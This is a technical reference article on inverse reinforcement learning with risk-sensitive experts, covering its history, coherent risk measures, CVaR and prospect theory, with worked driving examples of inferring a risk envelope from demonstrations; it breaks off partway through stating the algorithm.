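# Inverse reinforcement learning with unknown cost functions and conservative recovery of expert behaviour

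## Inferring what an expert minimises from what the expert does

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an observer watches a person or machine make choices, assumes the choices are good by some standard, and tries to work out what that standard is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the field to revealed preference in economics and psychology, the idea that what shoppers buy is evidence of what they want. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers have used it to teach robots and simulated cars tasks whose goal nobody could write down exactly.

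The *expert* is the party being observed. A *demonstration* is an observed situation paired with the action the expert took in it, or a sequence of such pairs. Most methods assume that the expert minimises an average cost, but people often accept a noticeably higher average cost to avoid a small chance of disaster. An observer who allows for this must use the expert's actions alone to infer both what the expert dislikes and how the expert weighs uncertain outcomes.

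### The forward problem and the inverse problem

A *state* describes the situation in enough detail to determine what can happen next. For a car on a motorway, it might include the positions and speeds of nearby cars. An *action* is what the expert does in a state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *cost function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the expert wants that number to be low. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed, so results about one also apply to the other.

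Reinforcement learning usually combines these pieces in a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the reward function. The *forward problem* is to compute the best policy given all of these. In the *inverse problem*, the reward or cost is missing. The observer has the expert's policy, or more often a limited set of demonstrations, and looks for costs under which that behaviour would be best.

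The observer also needs what Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model, an assumption about how the expert's actions depend on the cost. The simplest is that the expert always takes the optimal action. A common alternative is that the expert errs at random, but makes higher-cost errors less often. This assumption underlies maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described as the most popular formulation of the problem.

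Whichever model the observer picks, more than one reward usually fits the evidence. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the most trivial case, a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that fit the evidence equally well.

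### From control engineering to apprenticeship learning

The inverse problem first arose in control engineering. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) sought all the performance indices (the quantities a controller optimises) under which a given control law is optimal. Kalman fully analysed a narrow case: a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear control law, full measurement of the state, a quadratic loss and a single control variable. In this case, a stable control law is optimal exactly when the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. This means that feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the system's components.

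A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) studied the same question in human operators in a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*. They objected that engineers would choose a performance index, compute the optimal controller, and change the index until the controller's behaviour seemed good, so that the real criterion was the engineer's judgement. They proposed instead to assume that a human operator's control is optimal and compute the index that makes it so. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimise. They also recognised that if the loss function can be chosen freely, any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some choice, so the observer has to restrict the candidates beforehand.

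Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem to machine learning under its present name, with models of human and animal behaviour as one intended use. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated it for Markov decision processes. They characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, and derived three algorithms. Two need the expert's whole policy, and the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell also met the problem that Obermayer and Muckler had described, that a large set of rewards fits, and called it degeneracy. As a heuristic, they chose a reward from this set that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

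*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned this kind of inference into a practical way of teaching machines. Its leading example was driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down this trade-off with any confidence, whereas showing someone how to drive is much easier.

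### Why infer a cost instead of copying the actions

The obvious alternative is to record what the expert did in each state and copy it. On a motorway this soon fails, because the traffic is different every time and the recorded manoeuvre no longer fits. More generally, Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies and a planner can compute a new policy from it.

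Abbeel and Ng made the reward learnable by writing it as a weighted sum of *features*, which are known, measurable quantities. Their driving simulator had fifteen: five for the car's lateral position (three lanes and the verge on either side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w the list of unknown weights, the reward is w · φ(s), each feature times its weight, added up. Because the sum is linear, the total expected reward of a policy π is

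w · μ(π),

where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy is expected to collect. So if a learner finds a policy whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in reward by at most ε. This holds for every set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. The learner does not need to know which of them the expert has.

Their algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin has shrunk to ε. They prove a bound on the number of rounds that grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states.

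In a grid world of 128 by 128 cells, the algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a method that copied the expert's action in states the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. In the driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes, including a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five styles as far as one could judge by eye, since there was no true reward to measure them against. The learned weights mostly made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one.

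Abbeel and Ng prove that the learned policy performs about as well as the expert's, but not that the learned weights recover the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate observe that a wrong reward does no harm in imitation learning as long as it helps to imitate the expert, whereas understanding the expert's motives requires the right one. The lack of a guarantee also somewhat weakens the argument from changed environments, because a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour on one road may lead to different behaviour from the expert's on another.

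### What may be unknown

An observer may be ignorant of the cost function, of the attitude to risk, or of the constraints, and these call for different methods.

The *cost function* ranks outcomes. The *attitude to risk* turns an uncertain cost into a single number, so that the expert can compare gambles. For a risk-neutral expert, that number is the average cost. For a cautious expert, it is closer to the worst case, as though the expert took the average under the least favourable of several sets of probabilities. The *constraints* rule out certain states and actions, such as crossing a solid line, however much they would reduce the cost.

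Abbeel and Ng, like most of the field, assumed that the expert was risk-neutral and treated only the cost as unknown. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) treats the expert's attitude to risk as unknown, both when the observer knows the cost and when the observer does not. It extends a first version by Majumdar and others from earlier the same year. Scobee and Sastry start from a known reward and look for the constraints that best explain why the expert does not simply maximise it.

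| Study | Cost function | Attitude to risk | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | unknown | assumed neutral | known |
| Singh and colleagues, known-cost case | known | unknown | known |
| Singh and colleagues, unknown-cost case | unknown | unknown | known |
| Scobee and Sastry | known | fixed by the behavioural model | unknown |

Whether the cost is known matters most for what an observer can conclude about risk. A known cost is realistic when, for instance, an experimenter pays people by a published formula. Every departure from the risk-neutral choice is then evidence about their attitude to risk. If the cost is unknown, the same behaviour might be due to the cost rather than to their attitude to risk.

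For the unknown-cost case Singh and colleagues also use features. With H features the cost is

C = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + c_Hφ_H,

and the observer has to find the weights c₁ to c_H. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. This excludes no behaviour. A feature that the expert likes can enter with its sign reversed, which takes care of negative weights. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying the whole cost by a positive number leaves the best action where it was: weights of 1 and 3 describe the same expert as weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

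Using a list of features assumes that the list includes everything the expert cares about. If something is missing, no choice of weights is right. Abbeel and Ng show that, for their method, the resulting loss in performance is at most of the order of the largest error that the omission causes in the reward.

### How an optimal action becomes an equation

Singh and colleagues use the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* to extract information from a demonstration, as Englert and Toussaint did for inverse optimal control in 2015. These are equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem satisfies under standard regularity conditions. An example with one variable shows how they work.

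Suppose that the expert sets a dial u anywhere from 0 to 1 so as to minimise a smooth cost f(u), and settles on u\*. If u\* lies strictly between the limits, the slope of f there must be zero, since otherwise a small turn one way or the other would lower the cost. If u\* is 1, the slope may be negative, because the expert would have liked to go further and the dial stopped. It cannot be positive, because then turning the dial back would have helped. At 0 the signs are reversed. The KKT conditions express all of this with two extra numbers, the multipliers σ₊ and σ₋, neither of which may be negative:

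f′(u\*) + σ₊ − σ₋ = 0

σ₊ (u\* − 1) = 0

σ₋ (0 − u\*) = 0

The second line forces σ₊ to be zero unless the dial is at its upper limit, and the third does the same for σ₋ at the lower limit.

In the forward problem, f is given and one solves for u\*. The inverse problem uses the same conditions, but u\* is observed and f is unknown. Let the cost be f(u) = (u − a)², where a is a preferred setting that the observer does not know. The slope is 2(u − a). If the expert stops at 0.6, then 2(0.6 − a) = 0, so a is 0.6. If the expert stops at the upper limit of 1, then 2(1 − a) + σ₊ = 0 with σ₊ at least zero, so the observer learns only that a is 1 or more. An expert who prefers 1 and one who prefers 1.4 would both turn the dial as far as it goes. An action at its limit therefore gives less information about a than one in the interior.

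If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the first line becomes

c₁φ₁′(u\*) + … + c_Hφ_H′(u\*) + σ₊ − σ₋ = 0.

The observer can compute every slope φ′ at the observed action, so the equations are linear in the unknown weights and multipliers. Each demonstration supplies one equation for every component of the action, and linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can handle many of them. Because the weights sum to one, they cannot all be zero, which rules out the trivial solution.

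The KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum, and they are also sufficient if the cost is convex (bowl-shaped) in the action. If the cost is not convex, a point of zero slope might be a local maximum. Inference relies mainly on necessity. If the expert did optimise, the true cost satisfies the conditions, so an observer who keeps every cost that satisfies them keeps the true one, perhaps along with some that do not explain the action at all. This reasoning fails if the expert only comes close to the optimum, because the slope of the true cost at the observed action is then not exactly zero and the conditions may exclude that cost.

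### A driver behind a car that may brake

The following example, devised for this reference, is small enough to solve by hand. It greatly simplifies a simulated game in which Singh and colleagues had ten people follow an erratic leading car as closely as possible without hitting it.

A driver chooses a gap u behind another car, where 0 is the smallest gap available and 1 the largest. The car in front then either brakes or does not. This outcome is the *disturbance*, one of a finite list of possible events that the driver does not control and that determine which cost applies. If the car in front does not brake, the cost is u², because a wide gap means falling behind. If it brakes, the cost is (1 − u)², because a narrow gap is dangerous. A gap of 0.2 therefore has a cost of 0.04 if the car in front does not brake and 0.64 if it does.

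Let q be the probability of braking. The expected cost is

(1 − q)u² + q(1 − u)²,

and its slope is 2(1 − q)u − 2q(1 − u), which simplifies to 2(u − q). The slope is zero at u = q, and the cost is convex, so this is the minimum. A risk-neutral driver sets the gap equal to the probability of braking. With q at 0.3 the best gap is 0.3, at an expected cost of 0.21. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.5 would cost 0.22 and 0.25.

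An observer who sees a gap of 0.3 can use the same equation to infer that the driver is acting on a braking probability of 0.3. If the gap were capped at 0.6 and the driver chose 0.6, the KKT conditions would give 2(0.6 − q) + σ₊ = 0, and the observer could infer only that q is at least 0.6.

In this example, the cost is known and the probability q is unknown. The cost would be unknown if the weights on u² and (1 − u)² were unknown. q is the probability the driver acts on, which may differ from how often the leader actually brakes. Singh and colleagues assume their expert knows the possible disturbances but not how likely each one is.

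Suppose, though, that the leader brakes one time in five, and the driver knows this but still keeps a gap of 0.5. A risk-neutral driver with these costs would keep a gap of 0.2. Perhaps this driver dislikes near-collisions more than the cost (1 − u)² implies. Or perhaps the costs are right, and the driver is guarding against the possibility that the leader brakes more often than the record indicates.

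## How a risk-sensitive expert is modelled

The risk-neutral driver minimises an average. This suits an expert who faces the same modest gamble many times, because good and bad luck even out, but it handles rare disasters badly. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether passengers would be happy to hear that their self-driving car does not crash on average. Planning only for the worst outcome is no better, because a car that had to rule out every possible crash could not drive at all. A model of a careful expert has to cover the range between these extremes.

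### Known and unknown probabilities

Decision theorists call a gamble *risky* if the person knows the probabilities and *ambiguous* if they don't. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that in highly ambiguous situations many reasonable people make choices that no set of probabilities can explain.

The standard illustration uses two urns. Urn 1 holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn 2 holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. When a red ball wins $10, most people prefer to draw from Urn 1. The experimenter then changes the winning colour to black, and most people still prefer Urn 1.

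Let r be the probability that someone assigns to drawing red from Urn 2. The first choice implies that r is below one half. The second implies that 1 − r is below one half, so r is above one half. No value of r fits both choices. An unusual way of valuing money can't explain them either, because the prize is the same in both urns and only the chance of winning can differ.

The choices make sense if the person has a range of values for r in mind and judges each bet by the least favourable one. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour is worth $4 from Urn 2 and $5 from Urn 1. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the paradox with the widest possible range, 0 to 1, which makes either bet on Urn 2 worthless. The range need not be that wide, since any range that extends to both sides of one half produces the same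 preference. A narrow range is also closer to Ellsberg's description of people who do not expect the worst, but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates.

### Four axioms

Let Z be an uncertain cost, represented as a list with one number for each disturbance. A *risk measure* ρ turns this list into a single number ρ(Z), and the expert picks the action with the lowest ρ(Z). The average and the maximum are both risk measures. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. Majumdar and Pavone apply the idea to robots by imagining an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit ρ(Z) to cover the costs the robot may incur.

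- **Monotonicity:** if Z ≤ Z′ under every disturbance, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. A certain extra charge of 5 raises the deposit by 5.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ of at least zero. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

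Some common measures violate even these seemingly modest conditions. One that is popular in robotics adds a multiple of the variance to the average cost to penalise unpredictability. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its average plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second. A robot using this measure would therefore choose the second because its costs vary less, which violates monotonicity.

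### The risk envelope

The four axioms do not mention sets of probabilities, but they lead to them. According to the *representation theorem*, which Singh and colleagues take from Artzner's group, a risk measure on a finite list of disturbances is coherent exactly when

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], with the maximum taken over all q in P.

Here q is a probability distribution over the disturbances, E_q[Z] = q(1)Z(1) + … + q(L)Z(L) is the expected cost under q, and P, the *risk envelope*, is a closed, convex set of such distributions. A coherent expert acts as if they evaluated Z by its highest expected cost under any distribution in P.

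Every measure of this form is coherent. It is subadditive because the risk of the sum of two costs is computed under a single worst-case distribution, while the sum of their separate risks uses the worst distribution for each cost and so is at least as large. The other three axioms hold because they hold for the expected cost under each distribution. The harder half of the theorem is that no other measure satisfies all four.

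The size of the envelope P represents the expert's attitude to risk. If P contains one distribution, the expert is risk-neutral. If P contains all distributions, one of them puts all its probability on the costliest disturbance, so the expert considers only the worst case. Singh and colleagues assume that P is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Expected cost is linear in the distribution q, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and the expert needs to compare only finitely many expected costs, one for each corner.

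The envelope has two interpretations. The expert may know the true probabilities and exaggerate those of bad outcomes, or may not know them and guard against several possibilities. The formula is the same for both, which Singh and colleagues consider an advantage because driving involves both risk and ambiguity.

For robots, Majumdar and Pavone recommend two more axioms. Under the first, combining costs that always rise and fall together brings no benefit. The second, *law invariance*, requires equal treatment of any two costs with the same probability distribution. Law invariance would be too strict as a description of people, because someone whose best estimate for Urn 2 is half red and half black would have to be indifferent between the urns. Singh's group imposes only the original four axioms, so its model allows Ellsberg's choices.

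### Averaging the worst part of the distribution

*Conditional Value-at-Risk*, or CVaR, is a widely used coherent measure between the two extremes. At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of the probability. Take a cost that is 0 with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 12. For α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the whole 0.1 at a cost of 100 and half of the 0.2 at a cost of 10, which gives

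(0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 55.

| α | CVaR of this cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 100 |

The probability at 10 has to be split. For continuous costs, one can average everything at or above the threshold where the worst fifth begins. Here the threshold is 10, and the average of all costs of 10 or more is 12/0.3 = 40, which is too low because it covers the worst 30 per cent rather than the worst 20.

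The envelope of CVaR contains every distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.2, the probability of the cost of 100 can rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The worst distribution assigns probability 0.5 to each of the costs 100 and 10, so the expected cost is again 55.

The threshold by itself is called *Value-at-Risk*. It is not coherent because it violates subadditivity, and it does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a level of 0.3, the Value-at-Risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so someone minimising it would choose the second option despite the possible ten-billion cost, while someone minimising CVaR would choose the first. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking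 Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced Value-at-Risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

### Three drivers with the same costs

In the driving example, the expected cost of a gap u was (1 − q)u² + q(1 − u)², with q as the probability of braking. This is the same as

u² + q(1 − 2u).

The factor 1 − 2u is the extra cost incurred if the leader brakes. If u is below 0.5, the factor is positive, so braking is the worse outcome and the worst case uses the highest probability of braking in the envelope. If u is above 0.5, the factor is negative because the driver has left so much room that braking has the lower cost. The worse outcome is then that the leader drives on, so the worst case uses the lowest probability of braking. At u = 0.5, both outcomes cost 0.25 and the probability makes no difference.

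For a driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the risk of a gap u below 0.5 is u² + 0.3(1 − 2u). Its slope is 2(u − 0.3), so the risk falls until u reaches 0.3 and then rises. Above 0.5 the risk is u² + 0.1(1 − 2u), which only rises, so the best gap is 0.3.

For a driver who considers every probability from 0 to 1, the risk is (1 − u)² when u is below 0.5 and u² when u is above it. The first expression falls as u increases and the second rises, so the minimum is at u = 0.5, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1 without passing through zero.

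| Probabilities of braking in the envelope | Gap chosen | Risk at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 only | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In general, the driver sets the gap equal to the probability in the envelope that is closest to one half. Even the most pessimistic driver does not choose the largest gap, because falling behind is also penalised. Caution can also narrow the gap. A driver who is sure that braking has probability 0.8 keeps a gap of 0.8, while one whose envelope runs from 0.7 to 0.9 keeps a gap of 0.7, because this driver is guarding against the possibility that the leader does not brake.

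### Do people obey the axioms?

Artzner's group studied how to measure financial risk well, and Majumdar and Pavone studied what counts as sensible in a robot. Using the same axioms to model human experts assumes, as an empirical matter, that experts follow them, but people may break rules they would accept on reflection.

Positive homogeneity is the easiest axiom to doubt. Someone who allows for a probability of losing a fair coin toss anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts the bet exactly when the possible win is more than one and a half times the possible loss, whatever the stakes. Under this axiom, anyone who would risk $10 to win $16 must also risk $10,000 to win $16,000, and plenty of people would not. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom by arguing that multiplying all costs by a constant only changes the units. This is a good argument about converting dollars to cents, but it does not cover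 a bet that is a thousand times larger.

The mathematics has an alternative. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, also find it questionable that an acceptable financial position should stay acceptable at any multiple of its size. They concentrate on *convex* risk measures, which keep the idea that diversification does no harm but drop positive homogeneity. In terms of costs, these take the form

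ρ(Z) = max { E_q[Z] − penalty(q) }.

The penalty is large for distributions that the person finds implausible. Because it stays fixed as the stakes grow, it suppresses the pessimistic distributions when little is at stake and matters less as the costs increase. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it. Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, showed how to infer measures of this broader kind from observed decisions by changing a reference measure as little as the decisions allow. Li's method assumes that the losses from each decision are known. If the observer has to infer the cost as well, positive homogeneity is useful because it lets Singh's group make the cost weights sum to one without excluding any behaviour.

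Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity applies to low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that incurs one cost for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the two separate risks on the right-hand side of the inequality would mean.

The more serious problem in modelling people is that subadditivity rules out a taste for gambling. Suppose one gamble on a coin toss costs 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and a second costs 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Their costs always add up to 10, so at least one of them must have a risk of 5 or more. A coherent expert who believes the coin is biased may prefer one of the gambles to a certain cost of 5, but cannot prefer both. The model therefore excludes anyone who enjoys gambling enough to prefer either gamble to the certain cost.

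### Expected utility and Rabin's objection

Economists traditionally explain caution with *expected utility* theory, in which a person assigns each outcome a personal value, its utility, and averages these values using a single set of probabilities. The person avoids risk if each additional dollar of cost hurts more than the one before. Unlike coherent risk measures, this theory allows attitudes to risk to change with the size of the stakes.

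Singh and colleagues object to this theory by citing both the Ellsberg urns and a calibration theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. The theorem applies to a person who, at any level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If utility explains the refusal, the value of an extra dollar to that person must fall by at least one eleventh with every $210 of additional wealth. These reductions compound, so if the person were $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to them, and even an enormous prize would add little utility. Rabin showed that such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

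A coherent measure avoids this result. The person with the range of 0.4 to 0.6 also refuses to risk $100 to win $110, but will risk $1,000 to win $1,600. Positive homogeneity, the same axiom that looked implausible for very large bets, prevents the absurd conclusion. Rabin's argument applies only to utilities of total wealth, so it doesn't affect theories in which people value gains and losses relative to their current wealth.

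The two approaches can also be combined. Föllmer and Weber describe Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, in which a person converts outcomes into utilities and then takes the worst average utility over a set of distributions. Singh's group cites a 2010 comparison by Hey and others in which this kind of model outperformed various competing models for one-off decisions, though with more restrictions on the set of distributions. This result is evidence for using the worst case, but not for leaving out the utility function.

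### Prospect theory and experiments with robots

*Cumulative prospect theory* is the rival that robotics researchers have tested most directly on people. It changes both the outcomes and the probabilities. People value gains and losses from a reference point and usually weigh losses more heavily. They also replace a probability p with a weight. One common formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

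With γ at 0.6, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 13 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance counts as about 78 per cent. Depending on its parameters, the theory can describe people who avoid risk and people who seek it.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared prospect theory with a model in which people maximise expected reward but make random errors. They asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, although driving on had the better expected reward. Prospect theory predicted these choices much better than the other model. When the chance was 95 per cent, stopping had the better expected reward, and the two models did about equally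 well.

In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. In the laboratory, ten participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. They finished sooner, and the robot moved less, when the robot used prospect theory to predict which cups they would take.

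These results are evidence against risk neutrality, but they do not distinguish prospect theory from coherent risk, which Kwon and colleagues did not test. An expert with a coherent risk measure would also build the stable tower if the risk envelope extended just one percentage point beyond the true collapse probability, to 0.81, because the expert would then value the unstable tower at 19.95 points.

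Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, did include a coherent measure, CVaR. In an online study set during the COVID-19 pandemic, 82 people chose between three routes through a supermarket, where shorter routes carried a greater risk of being coughed on. On a scale from 0 to 1, choices deviated from the predictions by an average of 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.2 for prospect theory. Each model in that order had to do at least as well as the one before, because the CVaR score used the better of a risk-neutral and a risk-averse prediction, and the prospect theory score used the best of those two and a third, "risk-insensitive" prediction. A more informative result is that risk-insensitive choices, which CVaR cannot represent, were about as common as risk-averse ones.

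People also differ. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had ten people reach for a target while holding the handle of a robot that either helped or pushed sideways. A screen showed the probability of a push, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Some participants braced more often as the probability rose, while others braced almost regardless of it. Lin's group attributes the second pattern to strong risk aversion, but its own model permits a simpler explanation. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, a risk-neutral person with an effort penalty below 0.2 should brace at every probability in the experiment.

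A learner that assumes the wrong model of risk can also recover a worse reward. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn a reward from people's preferences between uncertain outcomes, such as routes with a small chance of collision. In preliminary experiments where the preferences came from risk-sensitive users, learners based on prospect theory recovered substantially better rewards than learners that assumed expected utility.

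Coherent risk leaves out gamblers, but there are still reasons to prefer it for careful experts. Prospect theory needs more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with little data could overfit them. Their robot must also know the probabilities that the person faces, which is seldom possible on a road. A coherent model needs only the list of disturbances, and its envelope can take any convex shape. It is also easier to compute with, because if every cost is convex in the action, so is the worst-case average, and any minimum the planner finds is a global minimum. Prospect theory does not guarantee this, because its value curve flattens as losses grow. If the observer knows the cost, one unknown set of distributions describes the expert's whole attitude to risk in the coherent model, and the optimality conditions for each observed action are linear in those probabilities.

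## Recovering risk attitude when the cost function is known

When the cost is known, the observer only has to find the expert's risk envelope P. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for bounding P from outside. The observer starts with every possible distribution and uses each demonstration to rule some out. Singh and colleagues later proved that the actions predicted this way converge to the expert's.

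In the basic version, the expert makes a single decision. The expert is in a known state x and chooses an action u within fixed limits, and then one of L disturbances occurs. Let g(x, u) be the list of costs, one for each disturbance. In the driving example, this list is (u², (1 − u)²). The observer knows g but not P.

### The expert's problem

The expert chooses u to solve

min over u of max over q in P of g(x, u) · q,

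where g · q is the expected cost under the distribution q. Since the worst case always occurs at one of the corners v₁, …, v_N of P, the expert's problem is the same as

minimise τ, subject to τ ≥ g(x, u) · vᵢ for every corner i.

Here τ is an upper bound on the expected costs at the corners. The expert minimizes τ, and the minimum, τ\*, is the risk of the best action.

This form also handles kinks, such as the one at the most pessimistic driver's gap of 0.5. When that driver's problem is written using corners, it has two smooth constraints, τ ≥ u² and τ ≥ (1 − u)², and the KKT conditions apply.

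These conditions give each corner a multiplier λᵢ, which cannot be negative. At the observed state x\* and action u\*, they are

λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1

λᵢ (g(x\*, u\*) · vᵢ − τ\*) = 0 for every corner i

λ₁ (slope of g · v₁) + … + λ_N (slope of g · v_N) + σ₊ − σ₋ = 0.

The last line holds for every component of the action, with σ₊ and σ₋ as in the dial example. The second line allows a positive λᵢ only at corners where the expected cost reaches τ\*.

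Because the multipliers are non-negative and sum to one, the mixture v̄ = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_Nv_N is also a probability distribution in P. At the observed action, its expected cost is exactly τ\* and the slope of its expected cost is zero, apart from the usual allowance for limits. For the most pessimistic driver, both multipliers are one half, so v̄ gives braking a probability of one half and the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel.

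### A bound from one demonstration

The observer does not know the corners, how many there are, or their multipliers. But some distribution with the right slope must exist, so the observer can search all distributions for those that have it and take the one with the highest expected cost:

maximise g(x\*, u\*) · v

over probability distributions v and multipliers σ₊, σ₋ ≥ 0,

subject to (slope of g · v at u\*) + σ₊ − σ₋ = 0 for every component of the action.

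The costs and their slopes at the observed action are numbers that the observer can compute, so this is a linear program. Call its optimal value τ′. The observer now keeps only the distributions that satisfy

g(x\*, u\*) · v ≤ τ′.

They form a *halfspace*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Majumdar and colleagues prove that it contains the whole of P:

1. The mixture v̄ satisfies the constraints of the linear program, and its expected cost is τ\*. The maximum cannot be lower than this, so τ′ ≥ τ\*.
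2. τ\* is the worst expected cost of the observed action over P, so g(x\*, u\*) · q ≤ τ\* for every q in P.
3. Together, these give g(x\*, u\*) · q ≤ τ′ for every q in P.

If τ′ is higher than τ\*, the observer keeps more distributions than necessary, but never discards one that belongs to P. The proof uses only the KKT conditions at the observed action, so it also works for costs that are not convex in the action, even if the expert has found only a local minimum.

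### The first cut

Take the driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and who leaves a gap of 0.3. At this gap, the cost is 0.09 if the leader drives on and 0.49 if it brakes. The slope of the expected cost is 2(0.3 − q), which is zero only if the braking probability q is 0.3. The linear program therefore has one candidate, and its value is

τ′ = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

The observer keeps every q for which 0.09(1 − q) + 0.49q ≤ 0.21, or q ≤ 0.3. The learned set runs from 0 to 0.3, while the true set runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The observer recovers the upper end exactly but learns nothing about the lower end, which does not affect the driver's worst case at this gap.

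The same calculation for all three drivers gives:

| True envelope | Gap observed | Bound τ′ | Learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 only | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, both outcomes have a cost of 0.25, so every distribution satisfies the bound and the observer rules out nothing. That happens to be correct for this driver. But a risk-neutral driver who thinks the leader is equally likely to brake or not would also leave a gap of 0.5, and the observer would again keep every probability from 0 to 1, although the true envelope is a single point.

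An action at its limit can be just as uninformative. If the road allowed a gap of at most 0.25, the driver in the middle row would choose 0.25. Any q of at least 0.25 would explain that choice, and the linear program would return q = 1, which has the highest expected cost, so the resulting cut, q ≤ 1, would remove nothing.

### Combining demonstrations

The full algorithm repeats this step:

1. Start with the set of all probability distributions over the L disturbances.
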